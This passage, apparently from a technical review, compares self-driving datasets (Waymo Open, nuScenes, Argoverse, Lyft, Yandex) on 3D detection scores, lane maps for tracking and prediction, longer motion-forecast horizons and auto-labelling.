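Weighting by heading accuracy hardly changes the score for vehicles. Waymo's own PointPillars baseline scored 63.3 AP and 62.8 APH on them at Level 1. For pedestrians it scored 62.1 AP and 50.2 APH, a drop that corresponds to an average heading error of about 35°. People look much the same from the front and the back in a lidar point cloud, and if a detector reverses a pedestrian's heading, a prediction model that uses its output starts with the person facing the wrong way.

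Distance was the bigger problem, with APH for vehicles falling from 81.9 within 30 m to 58.5 between 30 and 50 m, and to 34.9 beyond 50 m.

Both teams also tested tracking, and the results suggest that it depends heavily on detection. Waymo's vehicle tracker missed 40% of the labelled positions but confused the identities of two vehicles in only 0.14% of cases. On nuScenes, the best lidar detector of 2019, from the company Megvii, also produced by far the best tracks.

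### More scenes, or scenes from the right city

Sun and colleagues trained the same PointPillars detector on increasingly large random subsets of the training scenes. They write that they tested it on the test set, but their results table refers to the validation set.

| Share of training scenes | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (AP, Level 2) | 29.7 | 41.4 | 46.3 | 49.8 |
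| Pedestrians (AP, Level 2) | 39.5 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 53.0 |

More data helped at every step, but the gains shrank. For vehicles, each doubling between 10 and 30% of the data added about 7 points, while the last doubling, from 50 to 100%, added 3.5. All the scenes came from the same three places, so the test shows the benefit of more driving in those places, not of adding cities.

To answer that question, the team split the data into San Francisco and the suburbs (Phoenix and Mountain View). The two sets are nearly equal in size, with 409 and 389 training scenes. The scores below are APH at Level 2, taken from the paper's table. The gaps reported in the paper's text are somewhat larger.

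| Trained on | Vehicles, tested in San Francisco | Vehicles, tested in suburbs | Pedestrians, tested in San Francisco | Pedestrians, tested in suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 49.2 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 19.9 |
| Suburbs | 42.5 | 44.0 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| Both | 50.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 25.7 |

A vehicle detector trained on scenes from the other region scored about 7 points lower than one trained on local scenes. Adding the other region's scenes to the local ones, which doubles the amount of data, gained only 1.1 points in San Francisco and 1.3 in the suburbs. In the data-size test, doubling the data with scenes from the same mix of places gained 3.6 points of APH. These results suggest that adding local scenes helps about three times as much as adding scenes from elsewhere, though they are from single training runs. They also cover only one country and one set of sensors.

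The pedestrian results are harder to interpret because the suburban training scenes have 210,000 pedestrian boxes and the San Francisco ones have 2 million. The drop from 47.6 to 29.7 may reflect a shortage of pedestrians as much as a change of city, and the experiment can't separate the two. Adding suburban data made the detector slightly worse in San Francisco, while adding San Francisco data helped in the suburbs, where pedestrians were scarce.

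### Two designs compared

| | nuScenes | Waymo Open, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 6, full circle | 5, front and sides |
| Lidars | 1 | 5 |
| Radars | 5 | None |
| Laser points per frame | 34,000 | 177,000 |
| Labels per second | 2 | 10 |
| Classes | 23 | 4 |
| Night driving | 39 min | 34 min (without test scenes) |
| Map at release | Yes | No |

The difference in laser data is smaller than it looks in the table. Waymo has about 5 times as many points per frame, but 2.6 times as many per second because the nuScenes lidar turns twice as fast. A detector that merges several turns makes up part of the remaining difference. The difference in labels is also smaller than it looks, because the nuScenes annotations, made twice a second, interpolate well.

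Waymo's denser laser data leave less for cameras to add. The detector *TransFusion* has a lidar-only version and one that also uses cameras, and *BEVDilation* (2025) lists results for both. Adding cameras raised mAP from 65.5 to 68.9 on the nuScenes test set and APH from 64.9 to 65.5 on Waymo's validation set. The comparison is rough, because the scores measure different things and Waymo has no rear camera, but it fits what one would expect, since a picture helps a lot when a distant object has only three or four laser points.

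Radar has made less difference than its inclusion in nuScenes suggested it would. Caesar and colleagues tried PointPillars on radar alone, but the results were not promising. Later detectors combined radar with cameras, and *CAM3DNet* (2026) compares two of them with camera-only detectors that use the same image network and resolution.

| Detector | Sensors | mAP | Translation error | Velocity error |
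|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | Cameras | 55.0% | 0.48 m | 0.24 m/s |
| RCBEVDet | Cameras and radar | 55.0% | 0.39 m | 0.26 m/s |
| CRN | Cameras and radar | 57.5% | 0.42 m | 0.37 m/s |

This pattern is surprising because radar measures speed directly but position poorly. It may be partly because radar measures speed only along the line of sight and StreamPETR carries over more information from earlier frames. CAM3DNet itself, which uses only cameras, reaches an mAP of 57.1%, nearly matching CRN.

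Li, Sima and colleagues write in their 2022 survey of detection methods, *Delving into the Devils of Bird's-eye-view Perception*, that the smaller size of nuScenes lets researchers test ideas quickly. They counted more than 350 submissions to nuScenes leaderboards and more than 200 to Waymo's. Waymo's benchmark is a stricter test of how methods perform in new places, because its test scenes come from a separate area, while many nuScenes scenes cover places that the cars passed more than once, according to *Compressed Map Priors for 3D Perception* (2026).

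### Surround cameras and the view from above

The first camera detectors on nuScenes processed each of the six camera images separately. Caesar and colleagues ran their camera baseline on each image, then merged the detections and removed duplicates. A lorry alongside the car can stretch across two or three images, so that no single image shows all of it.

A bird's-eye-view detector merges the six camera images before it looks for objects. It transfers the features the network extracts from them into one grid of ground cells around the car and searches that grid. Objects in the grid do not appear smaller with distance, laser data fit into the same grid, and the detector's output is already in the ground positions that the planning software needs.

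The difficulty is that a camera pixel gives a direction but no distance. A nuScenes camera spreads 70° over 1,600 pixels, so one pixel fixes the direction to within about 4 cm at a range of 50 m. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual solutions. Lift-Splat-Shoot estimates a probability for each of many possible distances and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in proportion. If a pixel has a 70% chance of lying at 20 m and a 30% chance of lying at 22 m, the nearer cell receives 70% of its features. BEVFormer instead starts from a cell on the ground, finds the spots in the images where that cell would appear, and learns how much weight to give each of them.

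Training such a detector requires images and 3D labels in every direction, as well as exact camera positions. KITTI's four cameras all faced forwards and Waymo's left a 130° gap at the back, so nuScenes was the natural choice for developing the idea. Li, Sima and colleagues count the large, well-labelled datasets (nuScenes, Waymo Open and Argoverse) among the conditions that made the research possible. The lidar also helped, since some camera detectors learn depth from laser measurements during training and then work without them. Much stronger image networks, which appeared in the same years, contributed too.

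In August 2022, according to the same survey, the best camera-only detector was more than 20% behind the best lidar detector on nuScenes and more than 30% behind on Waymo. Waymo eventually changed its camera scoring to LET-3D-APL, which accepts errors along the line of sight up to a set tolerance but gives less credit for larger errors. nuTonomy had made a similar allowance for camera errors by using centre distances.

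Many later camera detectors replaced the grid with a list of candidate objects and their 3D positions. They check the candidates against the images and pass the list on to the next frame, which also lets them measure speed. In *RoPETR*, Ji, Ni and colleagues (2025) identified velocity estimation as the main weakness of StreamPETR, one such detector. They changed how it encodes position and time, and reached an NDS of 70.9%.

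### How Waymo Open has grown

nuScenes still consists of its 1,000 scenes, though it has gained labels for individual laser points and a more detailed map. Waymo Open has grown in several directions. Waymo first added 10.6 million 2D labels and later another 800 scenes, according to VentureBeat's *Waymo expands autonomous driving data set and launches 110000 challenge*.

Waymo now lists 2,030 scenes in its perception dataset, which *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) converts to 11.3 hours. That is almost twice the driving in the 2019 paper. The number of 3D boxes has grown by only 5%, from 12 million to 12.6 million, because only 1,200 of the scenes have high-quality lidar labels.

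The new labels are mostly of new kinds:

- 100,000 camera images have a class for every pixel, out of 28 classes.
- 1,150 scenes have a class for individual laser points, out of 23.
- Pedestrians and cyclists have up to 14 marked body points, from the nose to the ankles. There are 200,000 such labels in the images but only 10,000 in 3D.
- Every scene now has a 3D map of lanes, road edges and crossings.

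Waymo also published camera and lidar cutouts of 31,000 individual vehicles and pedestrians so that researchers can reconstruct their shapes. Two other datasets carry the Waymo Open name, one with tracks and maps for prediction and one with camera recordings for end-to-end driving. The end-to-end dataset has 5,000 scenes recorded by eight cameras, which together provide the 360-degree camera coverage that the original cars lacked.

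### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the nuScenes test set have risen a long way since 2019, most of all for cameras.

| Detector | Year | Sensors | NDS | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDIS | 2019 | Cameras | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| PQR3D | 2026 | Cameras | 71.6% | 64.9% |
| Megvii | 2019 | Lidar | 63.3% | 52.8% |
| FocalFormer3D-L | 2023 | Lidar | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| BEVFusion | 2023 | Lidar and cameras | 72.9% | 70.2% |
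| MV2DFusion | 2024 | Lidar and cameras | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| BEVDilation | 2025 | Lidar and cameras | 75.4% | 73.1% |

*PQR3D* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the camera record. Its NDS is far above that of the 2019 lidar winner and within a point of that of a good lidar detector from 2023. The training data have stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better methods and larger networks. The image network seems to matter a great deal. StreamPETR and CAM3DNet use the same one and have similar NDS, 63.6% and 64.1%. The two detectors above 70%, RoPETR and PQR3D, both use a much larger one, ViT-L.

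Detectors that combine lidar and cameras have gained about 4 points since 2023. The ranking of the best detectors is uncertain because small differences in procedure change scores by as much as the gaps between them. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), for instance, runs on mirrored copies of the input and merges the results, which usually raises a score. *MV2DFusion* (2024) reports 76.7% for a single model and 78.8% for several models combined.

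Some classes remain hard to detect. BEVDilation has an average precision of about 90 for cars and pedestrians but 57 for bicycles and 39 for construction vehicles. Fusion also depends on exact alignment between the sensors. In the BEVDilation paper's tests, shifting the camera data slightly against the lidar lowered BEVDilation's mAP by 2.6 points and BEVFusion's by 7.3.

BEVDilation is another detector trained on both datasets. On Waymo's validation set, it has a Level 2 APH of 70.1 from a single frame, 2.5 points above CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector. Its results on the two datasets show that the design works with both sparse and dense lidar. The scores can't be used to judge which dataset is harder, because the benchmarks differ in classes, matching and weighting.

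The highest scores on Waymo Open now come from Waymo. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a Level 2 APH of 81.8 on the test set with four frames of input, and Fu and colleagues report 81.6. The best earlier result in their comparisons was 80.2, from a detector that uses 100 frames.

Fu and colleagues give their detector a detailed 3D model of the static surroundings, which software builds from lidar and camera recordings after removing everything that moves. Points that don't fit the model probably belong to a vehicle or a person, and this clue helps most with distant or half-hidden objects. On part of the validation set, adding the model raised the detector's score from 80.1 to 81.7 and the computing time from 245 to 452 milliseconds per frame. The model doesn't have to be drawn by hand, but a car must have scanned the street beforehand.

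STELLAR relies on training data that nobody outside Waymo has. Its developers first trained it on 50 million short examples, most of them labelled by software, from more than 10 American cities. They then trained it on 600,000 scenes labelled by people, and finally on the 798 public training scenes. They measured what each stage contributed for a mid-sized version of the model.

| Training data | Level 2 APH |
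|---|---|
| Public scenes only | 66.8 |
| Plus 50 million examples, mostly auto-labelled | 71.5 |
| Plus 600,000 hand-labelled scenes | 75.7 |

The hand-labelled scenes improved results almost as much as a collection more than 80 times larger, although they were added second, when improvement was already harder. Within the large collection, more examples always reduced the training objective's error, but with diminishing returns. Li, Huang and colleagues put this down to imperfect automatic labels and to repetition in driving data, even between separate recordings. Sun and colleagues had found the same diminishing returns with 798 scenes.

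The full-sized model improved most on cyclists. On the validation set, its APH for cyclists was 6.3 points higher than that of the best earlier four-frame detector, compared with 1.8 points for vehicles and about 1 for pedestrians. The private data probably helped most with cyclists because the public data had few of them. The original release contained only 620.

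## Argoverse, 2019: lane maps as an input to tracking and prediction

Argo AI, a company backed by Ford, released Argoverse in June 2019. The dataset includes a map of individual lanes and the connections between them, whereas Waymo Open came out without a map and the first nuScenes map was only an image of roads and pavements. Argoverse has far fewer labelled scenes than either. Argo AI also tested whether a lane map helps software track vehicles and predict their paths.

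### Why public datasets had no lane maps

By then, self-driving teams had worked with lane maps for more than a decade. In November 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race in which driverless cars had to obey traffic rules on the streets of a former air force base. Twenty-four hours before the start, DARPA gave every team a file describing the road network. The file covered lanes, lane markings, stop signs and parking areas, and teams could improve it by hand using an aerial photograph (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, *Junior*, 2008).

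Junior, Stanford's car, finished second. Its software planned routes on this map, kept to lane centres computed from it, and worked out in advance which parts of each junction had to be clear before the car could go. Neither the map nor the satellite positioning was accurate enough to use without checking, so the software compared the map with the lane markings and kerbs its lasers detected. Corrections of a metre or more were common, and without them the car would often have crossed the centre line.

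MIT's team designed its car to give sensor data priority over a map that might be wrong. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, by Leonard, How and colleagues, reports that the car came fourth of the six that finished and still needed DARPA's file to navigate. Chang and colleagues note that the three cars ahead of it all relied on the map.

Public datasets lacked such maps largely because of the cost. *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft made one. Software merged sensor recordings into a model of the streets, and people then marked the lanes, signs and other features on it by hand. A route of 6.8 miles (10.9 km) took 15,242 annotations, or about 1,400 per kilometre.

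Carmakers were also building maps for their own use, and FenderBender's *Ford's Argo AI to Release HD Maps for Free* (2019) presented the Argoverse release as a departure from that. OpenStreetMap, the free alternative, lacked elevations and individual lanes. Argo AI published a simplified version of a map it had already made for its test fleet, so the extra cost was probably small.

### Lanes, ground height and driveable area

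The Argoverse map covers parts of Miami and Pittsburgh and has three layers. The lane layer contains 290 km of centrelines, 204 km in Miami and 86 km in Pittsburgh, and links each lane segment to the ones before and after it. Each segment also has a turn direction (left, right or none) and yes-or-no labels for whether it lies inside a junction and whether it has a traffic control such as a sign or light. Segments may overlap. For example, a middle lane used for turns by traffic in both directions appears as two segments on the same strip of road.

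The map has no lane edges, so software that needs a lane's outline draws one around the centreline using the average lane width. Lanes suitable for a self-driving car average 3.84 m wide in Miami and 3.97 m in Pittsburgh, but some cycle lanes are less than a metre wide, so their outlines are presumably several times too wide.

The second layer gives the height of the ground on a 1 m grid. A program can use it to delete every lidar point within 30 cm of the road surface, leaving mostly vehicles, people and other objects. This works even on hilly streets, where fitting a single flat plane to the ground fails, but it also deletes kerbs and low debris.

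The driveable-area layer, also on a 1 m grid, marks everywhere a vehicle could physically drive, legally or not, so it includes road shoulders. Annotators labelled only objects inside this area or within 5 m of it.

### Rival claims about early maps

Chang and colleagues call their dataset, Argoverse, the first self-driving dataset with HD maps. Caesar and colleagues call the map in their later dataset, nuScenes, richer, and Houston and colleagues call their own 2020 map for Lyft the most detailed.

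| Map | Public since | Lanes | Links between lanes | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, first version | March 2019 | None | No | Image of roads and pavements |
| Argoverse 1 | June 2019 | 290 km | Yes | Ground height, driveable area |
| nuScenes, expanded | July 2019 | 133 km | Since March 2020 | Crossings, stop lines, traffic lights and more |
| Lyft, with labelled scenes | July 2019 | Image only | No | Road geometry |
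| Lyft, for prediction | 2020 | 8,505 segments | Yes | Speed limits, signs, crossings, traffic lights |

nuScenes was nearly three months ahead of Argoverse with a map of some kind. Its 11-layer vector map followed on 1 July 2019, twelve days after Argo AI's announcement. But according to the changelog in Motional's *nuScenes devkit* (Motional now maintains the dataset), the links between lanes arrived only with version 1.2, for a prediction challenge in March 2020. Among these datasets, Argoverse was therefore the first with a usable lane graph, by about nine months. Argo AI's own wording has varied. The Argoverse home page still has "first", while Argoverse's *Overview* of the second edition has "among the first".

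The nuScenes team bases its claim to a richer map on the number of layers. Caesar and colleagues count 11 in nuScenes, 7 in Lyft and 2 in Argoverse, although Argo AI counts three in its own map. They have a good case on variety, since Argoverse has no crossings or stop lines. Which map is more useful depends on the task. Predicting where a car can go at a junction requires links between lanes, but stop lines and traffic lights are more relevant to whether it will stop. Motional lists some nuScenes lanes that don't connect to the rest, and in two Singapore districts the traffic lights have no usable positions.

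Sources disagree about Lyft's first map. When the company released its labelled scenes in July 2019, VentureBeat (2019) reported a map with more than 4,000 lane segments and 197 crossings. But Chang and colleagues class it as an image covering 48,690 m² of driveable area, and Houston and colleagues, who worked at Lyft, also list it as an image. The two descriptions can't refer to the same map. An area of that size has room for about 13 km of lanes, so 4,000 segments would be about 3 m long on average. Lyft may have drawn the image from a lane map that it didn't release.

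Its 2020 map does have the links, and it covers more kinds of feature than Argoverse's. The claim that it is the most detailed is less certain, because the comparison table by Houston and colleagues still lists nuScenes as having only a map image, almost a year after the 11-layer nuScenes map came out.

### Labelled scenes and mined sequences

Argoverse has two sets of recordings, one for tracking and one for prediction. The tracking set has 113 scenes, each 15 to 30 seconds long, with 11,052 tracked objects in 15 classes. Each car carried two 32-beam lidars with a range of up to 200 m, seven cameras with a combined 360-degree view, and a forward-facing pair of stereo cameras.

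Annotators marked which laser points belonged to each object and which way it faced. Software then fitted a box of constant size to each object's points from the whole scene, as Argoverse's *Overview* of the first edition explains. If a parked van hides the back half of a car in one frame, the box gets its length from other frames. The method works less well for objects that change size, such as a car whose door opens.

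A hundred scenes are far too few to train a prediction model, and most vehicles in them are parked or driving at a nearly constant speed. For the prediction set, Argo AI ran tracking software on 1,006 hours of driving and scored every track by how interesting it was. Turns and lane changes counted most because they are rare. Being at a junction, driving fast, changing speed a lot and staying in view for longer also raised the score. The team kept five-second sequences with at least two interesting tracks and chose the highest-scoring vehicle that was visible throughout as the one to predict. This left 324,557 sequences from 320 hours, and consecutive sequences overlap by 2.5 seconds.

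The lane map made this search possible, because a program can recognise a turning vehicle by looking up its lane. As a result, the benchmark concentrates on situations where a lane map should help most, and the map would probably help less in a test on ordinary traffic.

Each sequence gives the positions of all tracked objects ten times a second, but not their sizes or headings. A model receives the first 2 seconds and predicts the next 3. The data is split by location, with about an eighth of each city reserved for validation and a quarter for testing. There were too many tracks to check them all by hand, so some contain errors. Argo AI removed some noisy sequences in October 2019, and the revised set has about 3,200 fewer than the original.

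### Three paths through a junction

A lane graph can help predict the path of, for example, a car heading north at 8 m/s, 4 m before a junction. A program finds the car on segment A, whose successors are a left turn, a straight segment and a right turn. At constant speed, the car would cover 24 m in 3 seconds, 4 m on A and 20 m beyond it.

Suppose the left turn is an arc with a radius of 14 m and the right turn an arc with a radius of 8 m. The left arc is 22 m long, so the car would still be on it after 3 seconds. The right arc is only 12.6 m long, so the program also looks up that segment's successor and places the car 7.4 m along the eastbound street.

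| Candidate path | Segments | Position after 3 s, from the edge of the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A, left turn | 13.9 m ahead, 12.0 m to the left |
| Straight on | A, straight segment | 20.0 m ahead |
| Right | A, right turn, eastbound lane | 8.0 m ahead, 15.4 m to the right |

If the driver turns left at a steady speed, the left candidate is exactly right, while a model that extends the car's motion in a straight line is 13.5 m off. But the graph gives only the possible routes, not the speed, and drivers usually brake for a turn. If this one slows evenly from 8 to 4 m/s, the car covers 18 m instead of 24, and the left candidate ends up 6.0 m from the true position, which is a miss under Argoverse's 2 m threshold.

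Argo AI's map-based models use the graph in much the same way. They collect up to ten centrelines that the vehicle might follow and describe its past positions by distance along a centreline and sideways offset from it. In these lane coordinates, driving round a bend looks the same as driving straight ahead, so a model can apply what it learned on one street to another. The model predicts the next 3 seconds in lane coordinates, and the program converts the prediction back into positions on the ground.

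### Tracking: better headings, same accuracy

Argo AI's tracker discards lidar points outside the driveable area or close to the ground and groups the rest into clusters. It uses Mask R-CNN, an image network, to remove clusters that aren't vehicles, then links the remaining ones from frame to frame. If a vehicle outside a junction has too few lidar points to show which way it faces, the tracker turns its bounding box to match the direction of the lane.

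The main score is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 100 × (1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / true objects)

All the counts cover every frame, and a vehicle is considered found if its tracked centre is within 2 m of its true centre. The team ran three versions of the tracker on the 24 test scenes.

| Range | Lane direction | Ground removal | MOTA | Heading error |
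|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Yes | Height map | 65.5 | 15.3° |
| 30 m | No | Height map | 65.4 | 25.3° |
| 30 m | Yes | Fitted plane | 65.8 | 13.7° |
| 100 m | Yes | Height map | 34.2 | 13.3° |
| 100 m | No | Height map | 34.1 | 27.7° |
| 100 m | Yes | Fitted plane | 33.6 | 12.5° |

Lane direction reduced the heading error within 30 m by 10 degrees but left tracking accuracy almost unchanged. This is largely because the accuracy score depends on the position of a box's centre, which doesn't move when the box turns on the spot. The heading measure also ignores the difference between front and back, so random guesses would average an error of 45 degrees, and a box facing backwards counts as perfect. This probably understates the map's value, since a lane map can supply the direction of traffic when a cluster of points looks the same from both ends.

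The height map made less difference. Compared with a fitted plane, it lowered MOTA by less than a point within 30 m and raised it by less than a point at longer range. It reduced the error in the vehicles' estimated shape within 30 m, from 0.29 to 0.25. The driveable-area layer's contribution is unknown because all three versions used it.

In earlier tests, from June 2019, Chang and colleagues also ran the tracker without Mask R-CNN. The tracker's accuracy within 30 m fell from 73.1 to 23.5, mainly because of false detections. It depended far more on recognising vehicles in the camera images than on lane direction or ground height from the map.

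### Forecasting: more paths on the road, larger errors

For prediction, Argo AI added a score that a model can improve without being closer to the true path. If a model proposes n paths and m of them leave the driveable area at some point, its driveable-area compliance (DAC) is

DAC = (n − m) / n

If one of six predicted paths cuts across a front garden, the DAC is 5/6, or 0.83. DAC penalizes some bad guesses that minADE and minFDE ignore, but it is easy to score well on. A path into oncoming traffic passes, as does a prediction that the car will stand still, and extending each vehicle's average velocity in a straight line scores 0.88.

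The team tested nearest-neighbour models, which copy the continuation of similar past trajectories, and a simple recurrent network. Some models used the map to work in lane coordinates, while one nearest-neighbour model used it only to prune its predictions according to how often they left the driveable area.

| Model | Guesses | minADE | minFDE | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 3.53 m | 7.89 m | 0.88 |
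| Recurrent network | 1 | 2.15 m | 4.97 m | 0.93 |
| Recurrent network, lane coordinates | 1 | 2.92 m | 6.45 m | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network, lane coordinates | 6 | 2.08 m | 4.19 m | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbour | 6 | 1.71 m | 3.29 m | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbour, pruned | 6 | 1.68 m | 3.19 m | 0.94 |
| Nearest neighbour, lane coordinates | 6 | 2.08 m | 4.02 m | 0.96 |

When the recurrent network made a single guess, adding the map kept more of its predicted paths on the road but raised its average error by 36%. A likely reason is that the model has to choose one centreline, and the wrong choice at a junction produces a large error. Both versions missed 75% of the time, which supports this explanation, since the map version's misses must have been larger rather than more frequent.

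Lane coordinates had mixed effects on nearest-neighbour models, although Chang and colleagues write that these models benefit from them when they have more guesses. With six guesses, lane coordinates improved DAC from 0.87 to 0.96 but raised the minADE from 1.71 to 2.08 m. The only error measure they improved was the miss rate, and only with three guesses (0.63 instead of 0.70). Pruning lowered the six-guess minADE only slightly, to 1.68 m. It also raised DAC from 0.87 to 0.94, which is unsurprising because the pruning and the score use the same driveable-area layer.

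These first, hand-built uses of the map therefore improved the plausibility of predictions more than their accuracy, and plausibility did not always improve. With one guess, the nearest-neighbour model had a DAC of 0.83 in lane coordinates, lower than its 0.87 without the map.

In the June 2019 version of the paper, Chang and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion, that lane maps "substantially" reduce prediction error. The recurrent network's final error after 3 seconds was 4.67 m with the map and 5.19 m without it. But the network with the map made 5.9 guesses on average and was scored on the best of them, while the one without it made a single guess. Even with this advantage, the network with the map reduced the average error over the path by only 2 cm, and it did worse at a horizon of 1 second (0.80 against 0.68 m). In the revised paper, Chang and colleagues gave the same number of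 guesses to models that could produce several paths, and softened the conclusion to say that map data "can" improve accuracy. The plain recurrent network still produced only one path, so it remained unclear how it would compare if it had six guesses.

In a more informative control experiment in the June version, the team gave the recurrent network the centreline that the vehicle went on to follow, identified from its future path. The final error was still 4.82 m, only 7% less than without a map, and the average error was slightly higher. Choosing the right lane was evidently not the main difficulty over 3 seconds. Much of the remaining error probably came from mispredicting speed, as with the braking car at the junction. The revised experiments also suggest this, because several guesses at different speeds along a few centrelines worked better than one guess along each of many. With six guesses,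 the nearest-neighbour model had a minADE of 2.08 m in the first case and 2.60 m in the second.

Information about surrounding traffic made no difference either. The recurrent network's minADE stayed at 2.15 m when the team added the distances to the nearest objects in front and behind and the number of neighbours. Both inputs were crude summaries, with three numbers representing the traffic and a single centreline representing a junction.

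### Letting a network learn from the map

*HDNET*, a 2018 detection paper, had already taken a less rigid approach. It adds the mapped road area to the lidar data as an extra input and lets the network learn how much weight to give it. During training, the network sometimes receives an empty map so that it also works where no map exists. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a later method that extracts learned features from an HD map and combines them with the laser points. The later method raised the mAP of all three detectors tested, including PointPillars and CenterPoint.

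*Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports an experiment with a different kind of map, a cloud of 3D points reconstructed from camera images taken on earlier drives. The points' geometry alone did not improve detection, but attaching features from DINOv3, a pretrained image network, to each point did. The result may not hold for lane maps, because surveyed centrelines lack the noise of the reconstructed points.

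Prediction methods changed quickly. By mid-2020, Houston and colleagues described the leading methods as neural networks that work on a bird's-eye image of the scene or on a graph.

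## Motion datasets and the move from 3-second to 8-second forecasts

Prediction models on the first Argoverse dataset forecast motion 3 seconds ahead. A driver braking gently, at 2 m/s², takes 7 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, so a 3-second forecast can reveal an obstacle too late for a comfortable stop. Ettinger and colleagues consider long forecasts necessary for safe and human-like planning.

Between 2020 and 2022, five public datasets introduced forecasting tasks longer than 3 seconds. The task added to nuScenes covered 6 seconds, as did the one in Argo AI's Argoverse 2. Lyft and the Russian internet company Yandex chose 5 seconds, and Waymo chose 8.

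### Why the later seconds are harder

If a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) starts braking very gently, at 1 m/s², a constant-speed forecast is wrong by ½at², where a is the deceleration and t the time. The error is 4.5 m after 3 seconds, 18 m after 6 and 32 m after 8, so doubling the horizon quadruples it. A model that detects the braking still has to estimate it precisely. If it estimates 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, its forecast is off by 0.9 m after 3 seconds and 6.4 m after 8.

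Drivers also make new decisions in the extra time. In the first 3 seconds, a driver will mostly be finishing a manoeuvre already under way, but within 8 seconds the car could reach a junction where the light has yet to change. Past motion is less useful for predicting such decisions. Houston and colleagues tested Lyft's baseline model with and without one second of past motion. Including it cut the error by 61% for forecasts 1 second ahead (from 0.59 to 0.23 m), but by only 47% for forecasts 5 seconds ahead (from 2.74 to 1.46 m).

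Measured errors on Waymo's data grow almost as fast as the formula predicts. Ettinger and colleagues tested a recurrent network that made six predictions for each pair of interacting vehicles. Its minADE was 0.65 m over 3 seconds, 1.66 m over 5 and 4.16 m over 8. The error grew 6.4-fold from 3 to 8 seconds, while a constant error in acceleration would produce 7.1-fold growth. Errors grew more slowly on Lyft's data, from 0.70 m at 3 seconds to 1.46 m at 5.

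Models trained on short forecasts don't extend well to longer ones. Wilson and colleagues trained WIMP, a prediction network that uses the map and the surrounding traffic, on Argoverse 1 and tested it on a preliminary version of Argoverse 2. With six guesses, its minFDE was 1.88 m at 3 seconds and 6.82 m at 6 seconds. When trained on Argoverse 2, the same network had a minFDE of 2.91 m at 6 seconds. Part of the gap comes from other differences between the datasets, such as the cities and the choice of scenes. These differences also affected the 3-second result, since WIMP's error at 3 seconds was 1.14 m when it was both trained and tested on Argoverse 1.

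### Longer tracks, more hours and a larger map

A forecast can be scored only for as long as the recording tracks the vehicle. Argoverse 1 clips last 5 seconds, too short for an 8-second forecast, and their average track lasts 2.48 seconds. Ettinger and colleagues report an average track of 7.04 seconds for Waymo's 20-second scenes, and Wilson and colleagues report 5.16 seconds for Argoverse 2.

The average track length of 1.8 seconds that both teams list for Lyft is doubtful. Lyft's dataset has 3.19 billion observations of road users, recorded ten times per second. Dividing these by the 53.4 million tracks listed in the same tables gives about 60 observations, or 6 seconds, per track.

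Longer forecasts also need a map that extends further. A car at 50 km/h covers 42 m in 3 seconds and 111 m in 8. Each Argoverse 2 scene has its own local map, which includes everything within 100 m of the recording car's path. This is usually enough for a 6-second forecast, but a vehicle that starts 30 m from a stationary recording car and drives away at 50 km/h ends up 113 m away, just outside the map.

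Yandex's ready-made map images cover a smaller area, a square of 128 by 128 m centred on the vehicle. If the vehicle drives straight towards one side at more than 46 km/h, it leaves the image within the 5-second forecast horizon. Researchers can avoid this by drawing their own images from the underlying map.

Most driving is uneventful, so a dataset needs many hours of traffic to contain enough examples of each kind of turn, merge and near-conflict. In Yandex's training data, about 10% of the moving vehicles that models have to predict go left or right, and nearly all the others go forward.

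### Auto-labelling

Waymo's 574 hours, at ten frames per second, come to 20.7 million frames, about 90 times as many as annotators had labelled for the original Waymo Open. Waymo labelled them with software that works in three steps:

1. A detector finds objects in each lidar frame separately.
2. A tracker links the detections over the whole recording, so that each object gets one track.
3. A refinement network takes all the laser points and boxes that belong to one object, from every frame, and computes a new box for each moment.

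When a cyclist approaches from far away, the early frames contain only a few laser points on the bicycle, so its length and heading are uncertain. The refinement network corrects the early boxes using later frames, which show the bicycle from close up. Software in a moving car can't do this because the later frames don't exist yet. Auto-labelling also doesn't have to run in real time, so it can use larger networks. Waymo marks an object's position as missing in frames where the object was hidden.

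Of the five datasets, only Waymo's was auto-labelled throughout using the whole recording. Lyft and Yandex published the output of the perception software that ran in their cars, and Argoverse 2's tracks come from software with errors typical of real-time tracking. Replacing human labellers with software was therefore enough to make hundreds of hours of data affordable, and using the whole recording made the labels better.

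The size of the improvement is hard to measure because people also disagree about where an object ends. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a test in which 12 experienced labellers produced three new sets of labels for five Waymo scenes. Their boxes agreed at an intersection over union of only about 81% in 3D and 88% from above. For a car 4 m long, 88% means a lengthwise offset of about 25 cm if the boxes otherwise match. The software's boxes agreed with the published labels about as well.

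Ettinger and colleagues compared position errors on the same five scenes. Auto-labelling was nearly as accurate as human labelling, while a baseline detector of the kind used on board had clearly larger errors. The sample is small, and each method detected a different set of objects, so the average errors are not strictly comparable.

*DetZero* (2023), a later auto-labelling system, scored higher than the average human labeller on these scenes. But the human labellers worked from single frames, while DetZero and the annotators who made the reference labels used whole recordings. DetZero also produced fewer pedestrian labels than people did, missing some distant ones. A prediction model trained on such tracks would have too few examples of distant pedestrians.

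Small position errors matter more in longer forecasts. If two positions one second apart are each 10 cm off in opposite directions, a speed estimate based on them is wrong by 0.2 m/s. That error shifts a constant-speed forecast by 0.6 m after 3 seconds and 1.6 m after 8 seconds.

### Five datasets, five tasks

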